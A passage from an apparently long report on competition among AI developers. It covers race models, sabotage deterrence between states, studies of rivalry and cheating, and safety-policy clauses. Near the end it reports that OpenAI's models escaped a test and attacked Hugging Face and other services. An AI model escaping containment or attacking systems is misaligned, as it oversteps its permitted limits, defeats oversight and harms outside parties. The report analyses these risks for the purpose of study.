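$N$ is the number of companies, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. The constant $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a company one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

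If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, a racing company would accept another month of delay only if that month cut the chance to about 73%. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay even if it cut the chance only to 74.94%, because none of them would lose its place in the race by waiting.

| Companies | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
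|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan gets the 7.5 by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability and setting $\kappa$ to the value that makes them do so, not by measuring how much real companies want to win. The contest's part of the hurdle is what remains after subtracting the other two parts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the whole hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and the contest's part falls to about 1%.

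The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which incentive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after removing the hazard externality closes only 39% of the gap, because each incentive strengthens the other. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% in the less dangerous scenario. These figures suggest that the contest is a large part of the problem in both scenarios, but not all of it.

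Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes each advance in capability immediately. The companies then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because hurrying can no longer put one ahead of the others. This happens even though they are exactly level, the position in which the *Racing to the Precipice* formula gives no safety at all. Real open-weight releases don't have this effect, because developers publish late and keep much of their research private.

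### Whether a developer can rely on its rivals

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each get 10 if both are careful and 3 if both rush. A company that is careful while the other rushes gets 0. If rushing while the other is careful earns 8, Alder does better by being careful whenever it thinks Birch is more than 60% likely to be careful too. If it earns 12, Alder does better by rushing whatever Birch does.

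Askell and colleagues use this kind of game to identify five things that make companies more likely to be careful: more trust in each other, a larger gain from mutual care (the 10), a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 8 or 12), and a worse outcome if everyone rushes (the 3). They expect close front-runners to have more trouble cooperating, because each can gain more by exploiting the other's care, which gives both less reason to trust each other.

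Fear of catastrophe counteracts the pressure to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Near parity, both race if they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. As they come to see catastrophe as worse, each becomes willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and eventually to pause whatever the other does. Companies differ from states, but the same reasoning applies to them. The fourth premise therefore depends on what the leaders of these companies believe, which could change.

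Companies may stay in the race even if they expect it to end badly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In a hypothetical race between two companies, Alder and Birch, building AGI is worth 100 to Alder if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −300, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% whichever company builds AGI. Building AGI is then worth −20 to Alder on average, but letting Birch build it is worth −90.

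In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also leads them to put more of it into speed and less into safety. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

The models differ on how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors slow down too. The effect is much weaker in Gan's model. If one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to it only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. On Gan's figures, the employees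 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had good reason to doubt that one company could do much alone, though its restraint would still help somewhat.

Other findings are also mixed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a game in which two tied firms both pause until AI is too far ahead of safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

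### Whether a clear leader would be safer

If close competition makes developers less careful, a developer with a long lead should be able to take more care. With a year's lead, for example, it could spend ten months on tests and still finish first. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as one developer's computing power becomes almost free, because its rivals can no longer compete.

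A smaller advantage can have the opposite effect, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the leader isn't far enough ahead to slow down. For the same reason, helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can make the race more dangerous. So these results don't support the idea that a responsible company makes everyone safer by staying slightly in front.

Even a company with a long lead might not use it to improve safety. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a leader that no rival can catch has no reason to hurry. But a real company also wants revenue, and its leaders may want the benefits of more powerful AI as soon as possible. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't strictly hold if developers value performance for its own sake. A company may also not know that it is ahead. For example, OpenAI might not realise that its best unreleased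 model was a full release ahead of Anthropic's.

A clear leader would have no equally capable rival to check its work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case of a single project for all Western development. Fewer outsiders would then have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and the project would no longer have to compete on safety. Its staff could also more easily build models secretly loyal to one person or group.

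The more serious worry is that if AI progress became extremely fast, the first project to build AGI could gain the power to decide what happened next for the whole world. It might share that power, but as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out, only if it chose to.

A single project would face less pressure from other Western companies, though its own teams might compete with one another. It could devote more resources to protecting its models from theft, but it would be a more tempting target, and China might speed up in response. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

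Developers could also create a clear leader by agreement. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. To act on that promise today, OpenAI would have to decide that Anthropic or Google was careful enough and close enough to AGI to deserve its help, even though its own models were about as good as theirs.

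## Why close rivals may hold each other back

Rivals can fear the same disaster, and that fear may be enough to slow them both down. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea around 1960, when the danger was nuclear war. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies it to AI companies with a mathematical model in which restraint is easier when the leader is only slightly ahead.

### Restraint without trust

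*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as a special case. Most opponents also want to avoid some of the same outcomes. Workers and their employer disagree about wages, for example, but both lose if a strike bankrupts the employer, and workers may do best if they never have to strike.

Such opponents don't have to trust each other. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, despite their distrust. At the time, both countries had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty or gaining the right to inspect each other's territory. Each gave up some progress in weapons, but each also expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The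 pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union started testing again.

The five-premise argument for mutual restraint works only if rivals can test each other's models and recognise a weak safeguard. Schelling's kind of restraint requires only that Alder and Birch both prefer holding back together to racing, and that each finds out soon enough if the other speeds up.

### A race with a rising safety threshold

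In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh study when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, $g$, as safety research and institutions improve.

There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it may become more likely as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns

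$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. If both advance equally, both earn more.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. If they are above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is too far below. If one firm is ahead, the follower races and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to wait.

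The comparison is easiest when the hazard, $\lambda$, is the same at any distance above the threshold. For two level firms that start on the threshold, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is

$$\text{pacing} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing} = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values later profits. Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the hazard, so pacing is worth more than racing when $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$.

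The yearly rates in this example are invented, not estimates for real companies. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3, so the net benefit of growth is 0.2, and $g$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.3. Pacing is then worth 5 years of current profit, and the break-even hazard is 0.1.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in the first year of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategy can last |
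|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | Either |
| 0.3 | 26% | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.2, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they can still get stuck in a race. If they slow down together, each loses 0.25 a year in profit growth from its own slower progress but gets back 0.15 because its rival slows too. The net loss is 0.1, which is the break-even hazard. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 0.25, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh find that above this second cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm could do better by changing its strategy.

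Fiercer competition makes this trap larger. If $\alpha$ were 0.8 and $\beta$ were 0.6, the net benefit would still be 0.2 and the break-even hazard would still be 0.1, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.4. Faster safety progress makes the trap smaller, because firms give up less by staying on the threshold. In the original example, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.1, so permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2.

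Self-interested firms can still accept a lot of danger. At a hazard of 0.05, they race despite a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down sooner.

Timing also matters, because a model above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 0.2, two equally capable firms would pause if safety needed less than about 1.6 years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would lose too much by waiting and would keep racing. Firms that put off pacing until late may therefore no longer have any reason to start.

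### Why a short lead helps

Birch, the follower, races because it earns more as it catches up with Alder, and catching up doesn't make a disaster more likely. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Racing also shortens the time Alder has to wait for Birch. If Birch slowed down too, waiting would become less attractive to Alder.

Alder, by contrast, avoids the hazard by keeping to the threshold but gives up its lead and the extra profit that comes with it. The lead is the time Birch would need at full speed to reach Alder's present level. The larger the lead, the longer Alder has to wait for Birch to join it in pacing. These are the values of Alder's choices at a hazard of 0.2, calculated from the model's formulas.

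| Alder's lead | Alder waits, and Birch paces after catching up | Alder waits, and Birch keeps racing | Alder races now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 2.92 | 3.33 |

With a three-month lead, Alder loses very little if it waits and Birch does not pace, so it should wait if it thinks the chance that Birch will pace is above about 5%. With a one-year lead, that chance has to be above 29%. With a lead longer than about 2.1 years, Alder does better by racing even if it is certain that Birch would pace.

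This is the reverse of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a longer lead makes the leader safer because the race has a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line and a lead brings in profit for as long as it lasts, so a firm with a large lead has more to lose by waiting.

### When information helps and when it hurts

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their progress, so that a rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead because both then race at the same speed. With $g$ at 0.5, an eight-month lag allows a lead worth four months of full-speed progress.

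The longest lag at which firms can keep pacing depends on the hazard. With the same invented numbers, that lag is 4.6 years if the hazard is 0.2, but only about eight months if it is 0.12 and four months if it is 0.11. Below 0.1 firms can't keep pacing even with no lag, and above 0.25 they can keep pacing however long the lag is. So secrecy is most damaging when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would shorten the lag.

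In the version with a lag, hidden models create no risk until the firm deploys them. This is an important gap, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still unreleased. If internal models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret also endangers itself, which makes cheating less attractive. But it also exposes its rival to a danger that the rival can't see.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. They found that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, and that public knowledge of capabilities can make it more dangerous. The two conclusions differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

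| | *Racing to the Precipice* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| When the rivals decide | Once, before the outcome | Continuously |
| What they learn | How capable each team is | Whether the other firm has sped up |
| What they can do about it | Cut their own safety to win | Speed up in response |
| What a rival's success costs | Up to as much as a disaster | Some profit, but the business continues |

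If Alder decides only once, learning that Birch is close only helps it judge how much safety it must give up to compete. If Alder can respond later, the same information protects it, because Birch gains less from sprinting when it knows Alder would notice and race too.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Developers test their own models, so they can't choose the case in which teams don't know even their own capability. They can choose only whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public, and in *Racing to the Precipice* either can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

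Competition for customers is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies release AI models every few weeks and can respond to one another. A final race to build self-improving AI might be closer to the other model. If a few months of hidden work gave one company a permanent lead, its rivals could never respond, and learning that the race was close might only make them hurry.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

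The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish each other only by racing, but states could take the much harsher step of sabotaging a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a proposal based on this threat, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had made earlier that year in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state that alone had superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try. The three men called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

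Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. To make this standoff less volatile, the proposal would have states agree on how sabotage escalates, discuss which activities would provoke it, let each other verify what their data centres are doing, and build those data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are hard to hide underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. An attacker might therefore not need to hit hundreds of targets. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025)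 warns that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain.

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. Schelling's work suggests that a threat of destruction also works only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies. The United States would have little reason to stop if it thought China would use the pause to get ahead.

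A more serious objection is that MAIM could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, but argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence would tempt states to strike first even without MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least make that temptation easier to manage. Their defence is reasonable if states already intend to attack each other's projects, but if they don't, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead them to consider it.

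Critics also say that nobody could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They also argue that vague lines can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

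Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. The first is that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). The second is that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). All three must hold for MAIM to slow AI development, which gives about a 25% chance. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that the conclusion can be unlikely even when each claim is more likely than not.

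Two arguments suggest that a state far behind in AI is more likely to attack its rivals than one a few months behind. Delaney notes that China might not bother with sabotage if it expected to catch up quickly by copying American advances. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

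This is one reason Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind while promising not to attack China's AI projects. He would rely mainly on making society and its AI infrastructure harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, partly because it wouldn't disrupt American progress, and neither plan would make anyone slow down.

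### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all at or near the public frontier. If two of them pace and the third races past the threshold, all three face the hazard. In Gan's model of three companies, one company's restraint achieves little. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of companies, though, because each of Gan's companies chooses one level of research effort for the whole period and so can't punish a rival that speeds up.

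Waiting also lets more companies catch up. Chinese developers are roughly four to nine months behind by most measures. If the American leaders moved at half speed and the Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the Chinese developers would draw level in about 8 to 18 months, or later if they depend on copying the leaders. Pacing would then work only if the Chinese developers joined in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming for human-level general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are probably too far behind to affect the frontier, but one reckless company close to it could be enough to end the restraint.

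Both firms must also believe the danger is high enough to justify pacing. Suppose Alder thinks the hazard is 0.2 and Birch thinks it is 0.05. Birch expects racing to be worth 6.7 and pacing to be worth 5, so it races whatever Alder does. Once Birch is level with Alder, Alder can't lower the risk by slowing down alone, so it races too. The less worried company therefore determines how fast both go. The heads of several American developers publicly backed pacing in September 2026, which suggests some shared concern, but their statements don't show how much profit their companies would give up. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

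This kind of restraint applies only to disasters that would hurt both companies. If Alder's model helps a criminal attack a hospital, Birch keeps its customers and may gain some of Alder's. Birch has no reason to slow down, and Alder has only the usual reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and its reputation. A scandal that brought strict regulation on the whole industry would be closer to the shared loss in the theoretical model.

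Visible progress may be the hardest assumption to meet. Both firms in the model can see exactly where the safety threshold is, but no real company can measure how capable an AI system can be before it becomes unsafe. Alder might believe it was pacing while Birch thought Alder had gone too far. One way to sustain pacing in the model is for both firms to race forever once either departs from it, so a single false alarm would end the cooperation.

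States also struggle to judge their rivals' progress, and the stakes are higher. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a standoff based on sabotage can be stable only if states have good visibility into each other's AI development. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials because much of its advance came from better methods. A state that relied on counting chips could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new commercial cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

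Companies can learn a lot from each other's releases, but often late. OpenAI's new models would have revealed some of its faster progress in pretraining this year, but a rival that had agreed to pace its development and relied on OpenAI's own figures would not have learned of the acceleration until nine months after it began.

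## Evidence on how competitive pressure changes conduct

Game theory can show why a close rival might make a developer more or less careful, but not how people respond in practice. Direct evidence on that is thin. One experiment put people in an imaginary technology race, two large field studies examined competition outside AI, and the AI companies have left a record of policies and decisions. Only the field studies compare people who faced competition with similar people who had no rival, and that comparison is needed to show that competition caused careless conduct.

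### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished.

Each player ran a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points straight away.

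| Points for the player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

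Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups. Players in the 10% group chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and far more of its members were South African. The difference between the 10% group and the others is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

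The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and averages about 99 points, even in the 90% group, because the chance of a setback is only 10%. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the rival.

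The best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allows for this, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result just missed statistical significance.

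Being ahead or behind had a less consistent effect than the study's title suggests. These figures come from combining the coefficients in the study's fullest regression.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

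After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely than level players to choose Unsafe, and players who were ahead were less likely. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The study directly tests only the first of these four effects. That effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and isn't significant without each player's opening move (p = 0.113). None of the findings about rivals' choices or race position was predicted in advance.

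The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the effect of the rival's behaviour. A player gains ground in this game only by choosing Unsafe when the other chooses Safe, so a player who is one step behind has a less careful rival, who has made exactly two more Unsafe choices. A player who then chooses Unsafe may be trying to catch up, or may just be tired of being exploited.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. It also leaves out harm to others, because a setback hurt only the winner. The players decided alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5, whereas a company has safety staff, lawyers and a reputation to protect. At best, the game shows that people can become careless when they see a rival being careless. OpenAI and Anthropic see much less of each other's safety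 work, so each may be responding to a guess about what the other is doing.

### Races among structural biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first. They put their results in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they race.

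They first estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone started working on it, by predicting its future citations from facts such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

Teams raced each other to finish about 11% of the important structures, compared with 7% of the others. They finished the important structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

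Hill and Stein found nearly the same link between a protein's importance and low-quality work after adjusting for how hard the protein was to work on. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. The link was weaker for these groups, although it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation.

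Finally, they ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences and randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Those who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, these results are good evidence that competition caused the drop in quality.

The work resembles frontier AI research in that skilled people with professional standards decide for themselves when a result is good enough, and they can't see how far their rivals have got. The survey also suggests that believing a rival is close is enough to make people hurry. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore cut a test short for fear of a rival's unreleased model, even if that model is further behind than the company thinks.

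But a poor protein structure does limited damage, and other scientists can replace it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, though they usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. An AI developer can also fix a flawed model, but the fix doesn't undo an attack the model has already carried out.

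### Leniency in vehicle emissions testing

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer is expensive because a garage earns far more from repairs than from the $11 or $27 test fee.

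*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for its model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass a little over one in every hundred cars that they should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect. If AI is similar, two close competitors already create much of the pressure, and reducing three leading developers to two might not relieve much of it.

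Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. Among ordinary garages, the effect was concentrated in cars built between 1996 and 2000, because the rules for those years made it easier to fake a pass by resetting the car's computer. These patterns are hard to explain unless competition led garages to cheat.

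New garages responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established garages did. They had few loyal customers, and 40% of the new garages stopped testing within a year. By analogy, the temptation in AI may be greater for a company trying to join the leading group, such as Meta or SpaceXAI, than for the three already in it.

In the study, as in AI development, the harm can fall on people other than the customer. A driver with a fraudulent pass saves money while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. A customer who wants fewer refusals from a chatbot may not care that criminals get fewer refusals too. But a business that lets an AI agent work on its own computers would suffer if the agent misbehaved, so it has good reason to pay for a safer one. The comparison therefore fits safeguards against misuse better than it fits work on making models reliable.

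The garages' cheating was also illegal, but the state punished few of them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. One competitor's carelessness could not ruin the others in either field study, so neither study can test Fudenberg and Koh's argument that fear of a shared disaster would slow rivals down.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, rates a model's dangerous abilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. The version from April 2025 also covers the case in which another company develops or releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it meets these conditions:

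- It has rigorously confirmed what the other company has done.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It says publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The policy's stated reason for the last condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the trigger more narrowly, mentioning only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". Under the policy itself, an unreleased model would be enough, although OpenAI would find it very hard to confirm which safeguards a rival uses in private.

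The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. Suppose Alder's model refuses 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and Birch releases an equally capable model that refuses only 60%. Criminals will use Birch's model, so Alder could lower its own rate to 70% without adding much to the harm. If Birch had the same clause, it couldn't then use Alder's change to justify going lower, because Alder would still be more careful. The last condition therefore stops two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but one careless company could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

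The reasoning fails when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If Birch's agents break into one hospital's computers, a break-in by Alder's agents at another hospital is no less harmful. The clause doesn't distinguish such cases from those where the reasoning holds, though OpenAI could decide that the condition about overall risk rules them out.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context, though it may redact or summarise this material.

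Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared, but GovAI found similar comparisons with rivals in five other companies' frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The clause clearly exists because of competition, since a company without rivals would have no use for it. Its existence does not show that competition has lowered any actual safeguard. If OpenAI used the clause, it would have to announce the change. Rivals' influence on the advisers' ordinary judgements could be harder to see, because OpenAI may shorten or redact the reasoning it publishes.

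### Anthropic's pause commitments and OpenAI's shorter tests

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy its commitments to pause under certain conditions even if competitors carried on. The change is therefore partly about competition, because without rivals there would be no difference between pausing alone and pausing together.

Falling behind may have led Anthropic to loosen its main safety policy, but a longer-standing belief that stopping while others continued would achieve little is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic could have held that belief whether it was ahead or behind. The timing does fit the first explanation, since at the start of that month Anthropic's best public model was further behind the leader than at any other time in the year to November 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 closed most of that gap within days, and a company is unlikely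 to rewrite its main safety policy because of one poor month.

A developer can change a promise without changing its conduct. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It also said that its commitment to developing AI safely hadn't changed. If its assessment was right, the old commitments might not have stopped it that summer either. Better evidence would come from a case in which Anthropic thought its safeguards were inadequate and a competitor was about to overtake it.

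Reports of shorter safety tests are more direct evidence about conduct. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. No other company had a model as good when OpenAI tested GPT-4, but by 2025 OpenAI had several close competitors. The race-to-the-bottom argument predicts that safety reviews will get shorter as competition increases.

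But other things also changed over the same two years. OpenAI moved towards faster automated tests and reserved slower expert reviews for models that seem to need them. It also began to release models more often, and a small update to a model that testers already know may need less work than GPT-4 did. Under its policy, OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. A shorter review is therefore weak evidence of less care unless it also missed a problem that a longer one would have caught. Competition may well have contributed, but these reports can't show how much.

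### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence that a company can slow down even when it has close rivals. In July, its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, it concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

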